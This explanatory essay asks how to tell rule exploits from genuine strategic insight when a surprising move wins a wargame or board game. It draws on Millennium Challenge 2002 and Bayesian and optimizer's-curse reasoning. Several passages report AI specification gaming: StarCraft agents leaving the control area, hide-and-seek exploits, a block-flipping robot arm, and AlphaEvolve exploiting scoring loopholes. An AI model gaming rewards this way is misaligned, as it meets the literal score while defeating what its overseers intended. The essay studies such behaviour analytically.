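# Telling rule exploits from genuine strategic insight in unexpected winning moves

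## What must be decided when a surprising move wins

Players of wargames and board games sometimes win with an unexpected move, which may be a rule exploit or show strategic insight. The two can look exactly alike on the board. A rule exploit is a winning strategy that works only because the game's rules, software or set-up differ from what the designers meant them to represent. A move shows strategic insight if the cause of the win also holds in the real situation the game represents or, in an abstract game such as Go, if the strategy holds up against best play.

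An early case comes from the Battle of the Atlantic. In the first weeks of 1942, the Royal Navy set up the Western Approaches Tactical Unit in Liverpool, under Commander Gilbert Roberts, to find out how German submarines (U-boats) were getting past the escort ships around merchant convoys. In the First World War, U-boats had usually fired from outside the convoy, but reports now described ships sinking in the middle of it. Roberts and his staff, most of them from the Women's Royal Naval Service, played the submarine's side on a gridded floor and tried different ways in. The only one that worked was to approach from behind on the surface at night, run in among the merchant ships, fire at close range and dive.

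A Type VII U-boat made about 17.7 knots on the surface with its diesel engines but only 7.6 under water, on batteries that full speed drained in about an hour. A slow convoy moved at about 7 knots, so a submerged U-boat could barely keep pace, while a surfaced one gained more than ten nautical miles every hour. Lookouts mostly watched ahead, and once inside the convoy the U-boat looked like another ship on radar. These reasons for the move's success could all be checked against conditions in the Atlantic. But if the staff had used a figure that understated how far an escort's lookouts could see at night, the same move might have won in the game and failed at sea.

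A result of that sort is an artifact, a result that comes from how the game is built rather than from what it models. Artifacts can favor either side. The unit drew U-boat tracks in green chalk, which the escort players, looking through holes in a canvas screen, could not see against the brown linoleum. Brighter chalk would have let the escort players win in ways that no captain could repeat in the dark. The unit went on to train more than 5,000 officers, according to *Women winning battles*, an account from Dstl, the British defence ministry's laboratory, so a false lesson would have spread widely.

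### Wargames, umpires and self-trained programs

A wargame represents an armed conflict without real troops or weapons, and its opposing sides react to each other's decisions. An exercise may use real forces in the field. Blue is the home side and Red is the opposing force. In a typical game, as War on the Rocks describes it, both sides write orders, and a team of experts uses data, professional judgment and sometimes dice to work out what the orders achieve. This step is called adjudication, and the people who do it are called umpires. In a large exercise, umpires belong to the control group, or white cell, which runs the event, rules on results and may override them.

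Umpires have never agreed on how much freedom they should have. The Prussian army's Kriegsspiel settled fights with tables and dice in the 1820s, but by the 1870s many umpires were using their own judgment because the tables were too slow (Epstein, 2026, *Thumb on the scale*). Both methods survive, as rigid adjudication, in which fixed rules and data produce the result, and free adjudication, in which the umpire decides. Semi-rigid adjudication starts from the rules but lets the lead umpire change the result. War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, describes classroom games in which fixed rules became the focus and crowded out the learning.

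Any surprising win depends partly on the umpire's rulings. The wargaming scholar Stephen Downes-Martin, whom Epstein cites, calls the adjudicator the dominant player, since whoever decides how moves turn out controls what everyone else takes for reality. Epstein measured how much rulings vary when AI systems are the umpires. He took 378 player actions from nine games, held every die roll fixed, and had the same AI judge rule on them twice. The second ruling changed 3 to 6 percent of the outcomes under semi-rigid adjudication and 14 to 16 percent under free adjudication. The experiment didn't test which rulings were right, and human umpires may be more or less consistent.

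AI systems now act as players in games, not only as judges. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) evaluates one in the Red role in a NATO crisis game set in the Arctic. Many of the best-known surprising moves, though, come from programs that trained themselves at board and video games. Such a program learns by reinforcement. It tries actions, receives a numerical reward (such as +1 for a win) and shifts toward the actions that brought higher rewards. In self-play, its opponent is a version of itself, so the opponent improves as the program does. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reprints an interview in which David Silver of DeepMind recalls that, during 40 days of training, the Go program AlphaGo Zero arrived at the corner patterns people had worked out over thousands of years, then dropped some of them for patterns of its own.

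That procedure does not distinguish a deep idea from a rule exploit, because both raise the reward. A program that finds new moves in some situations may also still play badly in others. The program in *Artificial Generals Intelligence* (2025), which plays the online strategy game Generals.io, maneuvered in ways its developers had not seen from the top players, but in a few games it got stuck in dead ends between mountains.

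### Allowed, sound, and true of the world

People who argue over a surprising win are often answering different questions. One may be asking whether the move was allowed, another whether it is sound within the game, and a third whether it would work in the real world.

Whether a move was allowed is the easiest question to answer, but it settles the least. Eurisko, the program whose strange fleets won a spaceship game's national tournament in 1981, broke no rule. Software can also permit things that no rulebook mentions. In a research version of the video game StarCraft II, the learning agents found that they could run out of the area where the researchers' program controlled them. The game's built-in computer player then took over and did the fighting. The agents' reward went up and the software had allowed every step, but the built-in player had earned the wins. Knowing that a move broke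 the rules is no more helpful in a wargame, since a real enemy does not follow the exercise rules.

Whether a move is sound within the game depends on how well it works against an opponent who knows about it. An opening trap in chess can win a queen from a player who has never seen it but lose a pawn against one who has. Such a trap is bad chess even when it is legal and wins the game.

The remaining question is whether the strategy would work outside the game. A strategy that wins a game can be a bad one in reality, and a game can also leave out what a good strategy depends on. By one of Roberts's accounts, the games at the navy's tactical school before the war had no submarines or convoys, though in another he remembered a short game with both. No U-boat campaign could win a game without them, but in 1941 the real one cut Britain's imports to well under half their pre-war tonnage.

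Even for the Liverpool unit, checking the games against outside evidence takes some work. *The Strength of the Wolf is the Pack*, a scholarly article on the Atlantic campaign, credits the unit's wargames with highly effective escort tactics. Admiralty Trilogy, a publisher of naval wargames, argues in a set of slides that Roberts misrepresented Buttercup, an earlier escort maneuver by another officer, and criticized it unfairly. So his recollections are poor evidence of how much his own games improved on it.

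### Where a surprising win can come from

At least five causes can produce one. Most of these examples are from the collection by Dharna and colleagues.

- The software or the umpire made an error. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, the seekers learned to climb on a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter, because the software let them push themselves along with their feet off the ground.
- The rules left out something important. An early version of the same game had no edge to its floor, and the hiders won every time by picking up a wall and running away behind it forever.
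- The starting position was artificial. To take an invented case, an exercise might begin with Blue's ships close inshore because the training area is small, which gives Red's shore batteries an opening salvo they would not get in war.
- One opponent, or one group of opponents, had a weakness. Diplodocus, Meta's program for a version of the board game Diplomacy without talking, played Germany as a naval power and left its border with France thinly held. Most players of France declined to attack, because they saw no threat in a Germany made of fleets.
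- The idea was sound. The poker program Libratus sometimes bet around $10,000 into a pot of one or two hundred, a habit that professionals associated with bad players. It beat them in 2017 although they received a log of all its hands at the end of each day, and large overbets have since become much more common in high-stakes play.

These causes combine. The runaway hiders needed the endless floor, the head start that hide-and-seek gives them, and a wall light enough to carry. The researchers ended the trick by enclosing the space and left the head start unchanged, so the missing boundary is the natural thing to blame, though a different fix might also have worked. Much of the dispute over Millennium Challenge 2002, a US exercise in which Red's opening strike sank much of Blue's fleet, is about how much credit each cause of this kind deserves.

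Diplodocus's naval Germany opening is harder to classify, because whether it counts as insight depends on the opponents one expects to face. It relied on a mistake by France, which points to weak opposition, but Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop another of Meta's Diplomacy programs, suspects that experienced players would raise their average results by adopting it. If most people who play France hesitate, the gamble improves Germany's results on average, even though a France that has studied the opening could punish it. Zijlstra still avoids the full version because he considers it too much of a commitment.

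Soon after Admiral Max Horton took over Western Approaches Command in November 1942, he visited the unit in Liverpool and played a U-boat commander, drawing on his long service in submarines. Janet Okell, a twenty-year-old naval rating, commanded the escorts and beat him in all five games. Her tactics may have been sound, but she also knew the game far better than a visitor could, and the game may have made escorts more effective than they were at sea. All three could be true at once, and a sixth win over Horton would not have shown how much each contributed.

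### Why Go is a different case

The rules of Go define the game and do not represent anything outside it. When the program AlphaGo played Move 37 against Lee Sedol in 2016, nobody had to ask whether the move would work on a real battlefield, only whether it was the best play. Rule exploits, in the sense used here, are therefore hardly possible in Go, though a faulty scoring program or a broken clock could produce one. The same is true of poker.

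A wargame's rules describe something outside the game, and the description may be wrong. How people use a game matters more here than its theme. Diplomacy has a map of Europe before the First World War, but nobody uses it to learn naval policy, so for practical purposes it is a closed game like Go. StarCraft II is science fiction, yet DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used games like it as testbeds in its Gamebreaker program, launched in 2020. According to *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), the program's AI systems were meant to find imbalances and exploit rule sets in order to discover unconventional strategies that human commanders might overlook. A strategy found this way could teach a commander something or reveal a fault in the game's rules, and someone still had to work out which.

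Worman and Rooney (2025), political scientists at RAND who work on wargames, ask what analysts can learn about a game itself from contests involving AI players. They see a use for AI where analysts have clear measures and can check the results by other means. They warn of a "mirage of knowledge" when an AI system impersonates an enemy decision-maker.

### Surprise and the designer's intent

An evaluator who rejects every unforeseen win discards the one thing that, on the economist Thomas Schelling's argument, only a game can provide. In a 1987 essay on war games, quoted at length by the blog Conversable Economist (2020), Schelling wrote that games motivate people and let them try out policies they would not yet endorse, but that none of this shows a game can find anything careful analysis could not. He based the distinctive value of games on an "impossibility theorem", which holds that however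 rigorous a person's analysis, he cannot "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him". In a game, an opponent can play a move that would never have occurred to him.

Designers, like planners, cannot list what would never occur to them, so their rules contain oversights. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a DeepMind article that gathered about 60 examples of the behavior, traces exploits of simulator bugs to false assumptions about details that had not occurred to the designer, who most likely never made those assumptions explicitly. An unforeseen winning move may therefore reveal a gap in the planner's thinking about war or in the designer's thinking about the game, and the surprise feels the same in both cases.

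Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as behavior that satisfies the literal statement of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Their example is a simulated robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The researchers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face when the arm was not touching the block. The arm collected the reward by flipping the red block upside down, raising its bottom face. Krakovna and colleagues compare this with Move 37, which was also a novel solution found by an optimizing program. The tasks differed because winning at Go was exactly what AlphaGo's designers wanted, whereas the height of the bottom face was a stand-in for stacking the block. They place unexpected solutions on a spectrum between these two cases and concede that they have no objective way to tell the two kinds apart.

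The label therefore depends on knowing what the designer intended. Someone who saw only the reward formula and the flipped block would think the agent had done the task well. The label also depends on the researcher's purpose. As Krakovna and colleagues point out, the flip is a good result for a researcher who wants to know whether a learning algorithm can maximize a score, but not for one who wants stacked blocks. Even clear cases of gaming can be hard to classify further. Dharna and colleagues separate flawed rewards from flawed environments, and they put the StarCraft agents that ran out of bounds under flawed environments because the researchers repaired the boundary. If the researchers had instead penalized the agents for leaving, the same behavior would have belonged under flawed rewards.

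In a wargame, the designer's intent is only part of the standard, because the designer can be wrong about war. If Red wins by doing something the designer never meant to permit, but a real enemy could do it too, the move is a strategic insight, even if it spoils the exercise, and the designer's assumption was wrong. A win can also be mistaken for insight when a player fights exactly as the designer hoped but wins because of a wrong number in a table of weapon ranges. Nothing about such a win looks like cheating, so people may not think to check the table.

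## How much a win proves by itself

A win is good evidence that a strategy works in the game, but it reveals little about why, because rule exploits and strategic insights both tend to win. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability from new evidence, a win alone does little to distinguish the two.

### Counting wins with Bayes' rule

Suppose an evaluator thinks a surprising plan, not yet played, is equally likely to be an insight or an exploit. Suppose also that an insight would win 70 percent of the time and an exploit 95 percent. The exploit's rate is higher because sound plans sometimes fail through bad dice or a good defense, while an exploit works through the game's mechanics and may leave the opponent no way to respond. These figures are invented, and an evaluator can substitute others.

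Now picture 2,000 such plans, half of them insights and half exploits. Of the 1,000 insights, 700 win, and of the 1,000 exploits, 950 win. That makes 1,650 winners, of which 700, or 42 percent, are insights. The win has slightly lowered the chance that the plan is an insight. Bayes' rule expresses the same count as a formula, in which the upright bar means "given":

P(insight | win) = P(insight) × P(win | insight) / P(win)

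Here P(win) is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.825, so the chance of insight given the win is 0.35 / 0.825, or about 0.42. The calculation is quicker in odds. The odds of insight against exploit after the win equal the odds before it multiplied by 0.7 / 0.95, or about 0.74. The win changes the odds only by this multiplier, called the likelihood ratio. Even if the evaluator's figures are badly wrong and a win is actually twice as likely from an insight as from an exploit, the chance of insight rises only from 50 to 67 percent.

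More wins under the same rules don't strengthen the case for insight. With the original figures, ten wins in a row would lower the chance of insight to below 5 percent, because a plan that never fails is more likely to be an exploit than one that sometimes fails.

The win does count against a third possibility, that the plan is bad and got lucky. Suppose the evaluator initially gave a 60 percent chance to the plan being bad and 20 percent each to insight and exploit, and that a bad plan wins one time in ten. After a win, the chance that the plan is bad falls to 15 percent, while insight rises to 36 percent and exploit to 49 percent. People who take an idea more seriously after it wins are therefore reasoning correctly, but they are wrong if they think the win also rules out a flaw in the game.

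To separate insight from exploit, the evaluator needs a test that the two pass at different rates, such as a replay with a suspected flaw removed or with the rules varied. Suppose insights pass such a test 80 percent of the time and exploits 10 percent. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 8, which makes it much stronger evidence of insight than the win was. Of the 700 winning insights, 560 pass, and of the 950 winning exploits, 95 do, so a winning plan that passes has a 560 in 655, or 85.5 percent, chance of being an insight. If the plan fails, the chance drops to 14 percent.

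### Why searching for a winner inflates its score

So far this section has ignored how the plan was chosen. If someone tried many plans and kept the one with the best score, that score is misleading, even when the game is as likely to underrate a plan as to overrate it.

Let a plan's score in the game be s = v + e, where v is its true value and e is the error the game adds. Measure both from the average plan, so that each averages zero. Assume that they are independent and follow normal distributions (bell curves) with variances σv² and σe², the variance being the square of the standard deviation, or spread. The evaluator sees only s. If the error is e, the true value must be s − e, and the likelihood of that combination is proportional to

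exp(−e² / 2σe²) × exp(−(s − e)² / 2σv²)

As a function of e, this is another bell curve, so its average lies at its peak. The peak is where e²/σe² + (s − e)²/σv² is smallest. Setting the derivative to zero gives e/σe² = (s − e)/σv², and therefore

expected error given s = s · σe² / (σv² + σe²)

The rest of the score is the expected true value. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) prove the matching formula for it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. On average, then, a high score consists of true value and error in proportion to their variances.

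The best of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution averages about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. Suppose a plan's score is the sum of its true value and an independent error, both normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Scores then have a standard deviation of √2, and the best of 1,000 plans scores about 4.6 on average, half of which is error. If the standard deviation of the error doubles to 2, its variance is four times that of the true value, and error makes up four fifths of the winning score on average.

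| Plans tried | Spread of error | Average best score | Part that is error | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 7.2 | 5.8 | 1.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 10.9 | 8.7 | 2.2 |

The less accurate game produces the more impressive winner. Its champion scores 7.2 instead of 4.6 but is worth less outside the game.

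Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They showed that anyone who takes value estimates at face value and picks the highest should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. With three equally good options and estimation errors that have a standard deviation of 1, the winner's estimate is on average 0.85 too high. The effect shrinks when one option really is better than the others, but less than they first reported. In *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, Smith and Winkler (2007) revised the expected disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 for true values one unit apart.

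The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in a blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), that choosing the top scorer may still be a good decision, and that the error is in believing its score. In the table, too, the plan found among a million has a higher true value than the one found among a thousand. Smith and Winkler recommend shrinking each estimate toward what one would have expected beforehand, which they call "disciplined skepticism". The formula above does this for the simplest case.

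Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in language models that rewrote their own instructions. In each round, a model proposed four new versions, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current version on a small set of questions. Hu and Tang then tested the surviving instructions on 600 unseen questions. When the selection set had 16 questions, the instructions scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on it than on the unseen questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

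Using more questions reduces the error in a test score because much of that error is luck in which questions come up. Replaying a wargame averages out the dice in the same way. But it doesn't correct a wrong missile range, because every replay uses the same wrong number, and a thousand replays may only make the evaluator more confident in that number.

### One plan against millions

A commander may think up one plan and play it once, while a program that trains by self-play may try millions of lines and keep whatever scores best. If the two plans have the same score and come from populations with the same spreads, the evaluator should discount their scores equally, because the formula for expected error has no term for the number of attempts. But a score 3.24 standard deviations above average comes up only about once in 1,700 single tries, while a search through 1,000 plans typically finds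 one about that high. The commander has probably also chosen the plan for reasons from outside the game, such as experience at sea, which makes a high true value more likely from the start.

Selection can still bias the evidence if people hear about the commander's plan only because it won. Hu and Tang consider a single candidate whose true effect is one standard deviation of the measurement error below zero. The error averages zero across all trials, but about 1.5 standard deviations across the trials in which the candidate appears to be an improvement. Surprising wins are selected in much the same way, because they become famous and the unsurprising losses of similar plans don't.

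Military planning software can already produce far more candidate plans than human staff. In a 2025 US Air Force experiment called DASH-2, human staff produced three plans of attack in about 16 minutes and AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Some of the AI plans would not have worked, and Major General Robert Claude described the errors as subtle, such as a sensor unsuited to the weather. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If the plans' true values and scoring errors had equal spreads, the expected error in the top plan's score would be about 0.6 standard deviations for a list of three and 2.0 for a list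 of 300.

This can happen even if the machine plans are no worse on average. Henley says the tools were about as accurate as people, and in the next experiment 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable, compared with 48 percent of the humans' plans, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. Better plans reduce the problem, but picking the highest of 300 imperfect scores still favors plans with the most inflated scores.

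### When a few errors are enormous

Normal distributions make huge errors almost impossible, but games do contain them. The missing edge of the hide-and-seek floor let the hiders win every time. Suppose the example with equal spreads also has a bug worth 20 points, which one plan in 500 triggers by chance. A search through ten plans hits the bug about 2 percent of the time, and a search through 1,000 hits it 86 percent of the time. When a search hits the bug, a plan that uses it wins whatever its merits. The larger search therefore picks a worse plan on average, with a true value of about 0.6, compared with about 1.1 for the search through ten.

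In this example every use of the bug is worth the same, so a very large search would end up comparing the plans that use it on their merits. This never happens if there is always a rarer and bigger error to find. Statisticians call such distributions heavy-tailed, meaning that when the sum of two draws is very large, the cause is usually one extreme draw. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then as the required score rises without limit, the expected true value of the plans that reach it falls back to that of an average plan. If the errors are sufficiently light-tailed and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value keeps rising. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang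 (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak version of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless, from a strong one, in which it does harm, and prove that which version applies depends on the tail of the error.

Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in reward models, programs trained to predict which answers people prefer, and mostly found light ones. They also say that their theorems on extreme scores assume error and value are independent, which is probably false in practice. The theorems therefore don't show that a particular wargame will mislead an evaluator, but they make it important to ask how large the game's worst error could be, which can't be determined from an average error rate.

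Gao and colleagues treated a large reward model's scores as the true scores and trained smaller models to imitate it. For each question, a language model wrote up to 60,000 answers, and the program kept the one a small model scored highest. As the number of answers grew, the average true score of the kept answers rose and then fell, which independent normal errors alone could not have caused. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the small models' training data. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the winner among ten answers was a sponge. Among 100 it was a tornado, which the small model scored much higher than the sponge and the large one much lower. Among 30,000 it was a pothole, which the large model scored even higher than the sponge, so single questions don't always follow the average.

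A model can also be accurate almost everywhere and wrong at the one point that a search selects. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a prediction model passes the usual checks, including evaluation on separate data. The model predicts that the chosen option will give a result comparable to the best attainable, but that option is worth nothing. The optimization chose an option in a region where the model was inaccurate, and the checks had measured its accuracy elsewhere.

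Mathematicians have had the same problem with AlphaEvolve, a system that repeatedly edits computer programs and keeps those with high scores. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system found loopholes in the scoring. One loophole arose because the scoring checked a condition only at separate points, when it had to hold everywhere. In *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), the researchers wanted a formula that would track progress through a geometric procedure. Early programs could score acceptably by counting the objects the procedure had created so far, which shows how long it has been running but nothing about the geometry. Redesigning the task and its scoring to match the mathematical goal took more time than any other part of the project.

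Extra computing power can't replace that work. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) finds that true gains grow with the amount of search only up to a ceiling, which depends on how many human-style comparisons were used to build the scoring model. In the paper's formula, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by only about 40 percent. The experiments were on language models, but a wargame probably has a similar ceiling, set by how much its designers knew about war.

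### What a doubtful win is good for

A 42 percent chance of insight may be enough for one decision and far too little for another. Call it a false acceptance when an evaluator takes an exploit for an insight, and a false dismissal when an evaluator throws out an insight. If p is the chance of insight, accepting the strategy costs on average (1 − p) times the cost of a false acceptance, and dismissing it costs p times the cost of a false dismissal. Accepting is the cheaper choice when p is above

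cost of false acceptance / (cost of false acceptance + cost of false dismissal)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives this threshold for programs that sort cases into classes. It points out that it can be right to act as if the less probable case were true, as when a bank refuses a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. It also warns against measuring the two costs from different baselines, an easy mistake when one of them is a missed opportunity.

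Suppose a navy would lose $80 million by rebuilding its doctrine around an exploit, and would forgo $20 million by ignoring a sound idea. Adopting the plan is worthwhile only if the chance that it reflects real insight exceeds 80 / (80 + 20), or 80 percent. A win that leaves this chance at 42 percent is well below the threshold, but passing the test raises it to 85.5 percent, just above the threshold.

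Medicine has a method for deciding whether to run a test at all. De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, describe how doctors can decide between treating a patient for tuberculosis, sending the patient home and testing first. A test is worth doing only if its result could change the decision. In the navy's case, it could if the chance of insight is between 33 and 95 percent. Below 33 percent, the plan would stay under the 80 percent threshold even if it passed, and above 95 percent, it would stay over the threshold even if it failed. With a stricter test that only 1 percent of exploits could pass, the lower limit would fall to about 5 percent.

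The doubtful win at 42 percent lies inside the range. Without a test, the navy should dismiss the plan, at an expected cost of 0.42 × $20 million, or about $8.5 million. Running the test and following the result lowers the expected cost of mistakes to about $6.3 million, so the test is worth up to $2.2 million, enough to pay for many replays.

### Judged probabilities and mixed causes

Every probability in these examples is somebody's judgment. An evaluator who starts at 20 percent instead of 50 ends at 60 percent after the plan wins and passes the test, and one who starts at 80 percent ends at 96. Two careful people can see the same game and test and still disagree about the doctrine. Writing down their probabilities at least shows where they disagree, and it works best before the game, when nobody has a result to defend.

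People are also inconsistent about thresholds. De Rooij and colleagues found that doctors said they would treat suspected tuberculosis only if its probability was at least 20 to 50 percent, while calculations from the harms of disease and treatment put the threshold around 2 to 3 percent. This is possibly because doctors mind causing a death more than failing to prevent one. A wargame's sponsor could be similarly biased for or against a new idea, depending on whether adopting it or ignoring it would bring more blame.

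Tests can also overlap, missing the same exploits. Passing two tests, each with a likelihood ratio of 8, would raise the 42 percent to 98 percent, but only if exploits that pass the first test are no more likely than other exploits to pass the second. Two replays that share a faulty radar model may provide little more evidence than one.

A winning move can be partly an insight and partly an exploit. Suppose an opening missile strike sinks ten ships under a game's tables but would sink four under accurate ones. The strike is a real danger that the game exaggerates, so either label alone would be misleading. The formula for expected error is more useful here than the two-way calculation because it divides a score into parts instead of sorting plans into classes. But it gives only an average over many plans. To learn that this strike would sink four ships, an evaluator has to correct the tables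 and recalculate the result.

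## Tracing a win to its cause in Millennium Challenge 2002

An evaluator can learn a lot about a doubtful win without replaying the game. The evaluator first uses the computer logs and the umpires' rulings to reconstruct the chain of events, then looks for the critical step, without which the win disappears. If a known flaw in the game affected that step, the evaluator can run a correction test by fixing the flaw and recomputing the result. The win depended on the flaw if it disappears, but a win that survives didn't need that flaw and may still have needed others.

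Millennium Challenge 2002 is a useful case because someone ran a correction test on its most famous result, though the test addressed one flaw but not two larger ones.

### The exercise and the strike of July 27

US Joint Forces Command, a headquarters that developed ways for the armed services to fight together, ran the exercise from July 24 to August 15, 2002, on orders from Congress. Zenko (2015), in *Millennium Challenge*, reports that it cost $250 million and involved 13,500 service members at nine live training sites and 17 simulation sites. The command wanted to test "rapid decisive operations", a plan for beating an enemy in weeks instead of months by knowing more about him and attacking his finances and political support as well as his forces. One of the plan's main tools was the operational net assessment, a pooled intelligence picture that would let Blue's staff predict how the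 enemy would react.

In the scenario, set in 2007, a rogue general controlled the south of a Gulf country and several disputed islands, and Blue had to reopen a strait to shipping. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, played the rogue with a staff of 90. Army Lieutenant General B. B. Bell commanded Blue with a staff of 350.

Van Riper assumed that Blue would intercept anything Red sent electronically. *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (Van Riper, 2002) describes how Red discouraged mobile and satellite phones, sent its most sensitive messages by courier and had control towers flash lights at aircraft taxiing for takeoff. He finished the 21-page report three days before the exercise ended. According to the National Security Archive (2024), the Pentagon kept it secret until 2024, when it released a partly blacked-out copy eleven years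 after a researcher had asked for it.

Blue opened with an eight-point ultimatum that ended with a demand for surrender. Van Riper knew Red's leaders could not accept it, and on July 27 he struck first. As Zenko tells it, Red fired missiles from launchers on land, from commercial ships and from aircraft flying low in radio silence, while speedboats full of explosives rushed the fleet. Van Riper remembered the attack taking five or ten minutes.

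Sources disagree on the losses. Zenko gives 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier, several cruisers and five amphibious ships, which carry landing forces. The Washington Post journalist Nate Jones also gives 19 in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*, but the Wikipedia article *Millennium Challenge 2002* gives 16. Van Riper's report counts four amphibious ships, not five. Some of the disagreement may come from whether disabled ships count as losses, because Van Riper's ship-by-ship table distinguishes ships that missiles destroyed from those they disabled.

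General Buck Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, then had the control group refloat the fleet. Real paratroopers and marines were waiting to make a landing, and the command had their transport aircraft for only 36 hours. Two days after the strike, the exercise director began sending orders to Red's units through Van Riper's chief of staff, including orders for air-defense crews to switch on their radars and absorb the Blue strikes that would follow. The control group also forbade Red to fire on Blue's transport aircraft and refused its requests to use chemical weapons. Van Riper gave up command and stayed on as an adviser.

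### Rebuilding the chain of events

An evaluator's first problem is that a log may record what the control group decided instead of what the simulation computed. The Navy ran its own experiment, Fleet Battle Experiment Juliet, inside the larger exercise. *Fleet Battle Experiment Juliet Final Reconstruction and Analysis Report* (Gallup, Schacher and Jensen, 2003) dates the Red attack to July 27 and names its targets as the Abraham Lincoln battle group and the Tarawa amphibious group. Its timeline marks both groups as "hit" and does not list the carrier among the ships sunk. Someone who had only this timeline would think that Red had only damaged the fleet. Evaluators can avoid this problem by recording the computed result and the ruling in separate columns from the start.

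Gallup and colleagues explain that analysts also need to know when each event happened inside the simulation, when the news reached the network, when the support software processed it and when a person noticed it. They say that collecting these times was a challenge. Most of the laptops that recorded network traffic drifted by less than a second over a twelve-hour day, but one drifted by almost eight seconds. In a missile attack, an error that large can make a defender's shot appear to come after the hit it should have prevented.

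With those cautions, the chain behind Red's win looks roughly like this:

1. The control group places Blue's ships in the Gulf.
2. Red concludes that Blue is about to attack and decides to go first.
3. Red passes its orders without alerting Blue.
4. Blue's staff misses the other signs of an attack.
5. Red knows where the ships are and can reach them.
6. Red's missiles get past the ships' defenses.
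7. The hits sink ships or put them out of action.
8. The control group rules on the losses.

To find the critical step, the evaluator removes each step in turn and asks whether the fleet would have survived. The couriers and signal lamps, which feature in most retellings, were probably not critical, because Blue had plenty of warning without intercepting any messages. On July 26 about two thirds of the aircraft in Red's plan flew a rehearsal over land, and Blue did not react. An intelligence summary from July 15 had already noted that Red's flights over water looked like training for a simultaneous missile attack from surface and air on an important US ship. If Blue's staff didn't act on these signs, one intercepted radio call might not have changed much.

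The evidence that the speedboats caused the win is even weaker. Van Riper wrote that Red's small boats, fishing fleet, pirates, mini-submarines and captured freighters "had minimal effects". He was judging the whole exercise and not only July 27, but his assessment is credible because he had good reason to credit his own unusual weapons. That leaves the missiles as the cause of most of the damage, so the critical steps are the ships' position and the failure of their defenses.

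In an appendix on simulation, Gallup and colleagues point out that nobody can use a simulation to discover something already programmed into it, such as the chance that a certain missile destroys a certain target. But when people have to notice a target, decide and respond, a simulation can show how well they do it. The game's programming determined whether Blue's ships could stop Red's missiles, so the sinking of the fleet is no evidence about real missiles. Blue's failure to see the attack coming involved real officers, so the game could reveal it.

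Major General Dean Cash, who directed the command's experiments, took the failure seriously. In a Pentagon press briefing on September 17, 2002, published by GlobalSecurity.org as *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), he said that he could see both sides and knew the strike was coming, and that Bell sensed it too but Bell's staff had no idea. Cash concluded that the operational net assessment had failed. He also conceded that the experimenters had made the staff use the new tools without changing its old planning methods, so officers with other tools might have done better. Still, the command wanted to test the new tools, and Red's win gave it a valid finding about them.

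### The case that the win was an exploit

At the same briefing, Kernan explained that safety rules and commercial shipping had confined the live ships to narrow training lanes close to the coast. When they entered the lanes, the software moved the simulated ships to match. This suddenly put the fleet just offshore, when it would normally have stayed over the horizon. Kernan said nobody had thought about this in advance, and Van Riper attacked at about that time. The Navy complained bitterly that it never fought that way.

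Kernan's other explanation was that the staff had shut off the simulated ships' automatic defenses. The defenses had started shooting at simulated airliners and merchant ships because the naval combat program, one of 42 simulation programs joined for the exercise, assumed a battle on the open sea. When a reporter asked whether cruise missiles had caused most of the losses, Kernan said it was possible because of the shutdown, but that he had not yet had a chance to assess what happened.

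Either flaw could make a sound defense fail disastrously, and both affect the critical steps. They deserve more attention than any other objection to Red's win. But Kernan was speaking seven weeks after the event and had an interest in the answer. The blog Naval Gazing's *Millennium Challenge 2002* (2018) is hostile to Van Riper and accepts that these flaws may explain the sinking, but it notes that the command's 752-page official report does not mention them as the cause.

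Kernan's account of the ships' positions also needs checking against the logs. He said that the software moved all the simulated ships, but the live naval forces that Gallup and colleagues list include two destroyers and a large amphibious ship and no carrier. The carrier was only simulated, so it had no live counterpart whose position could have drawn it toward the coast, though the software may have moved its whole group together. A record of simulated positions on the morning of July 27 would show whether the carrier moved with the other ships.

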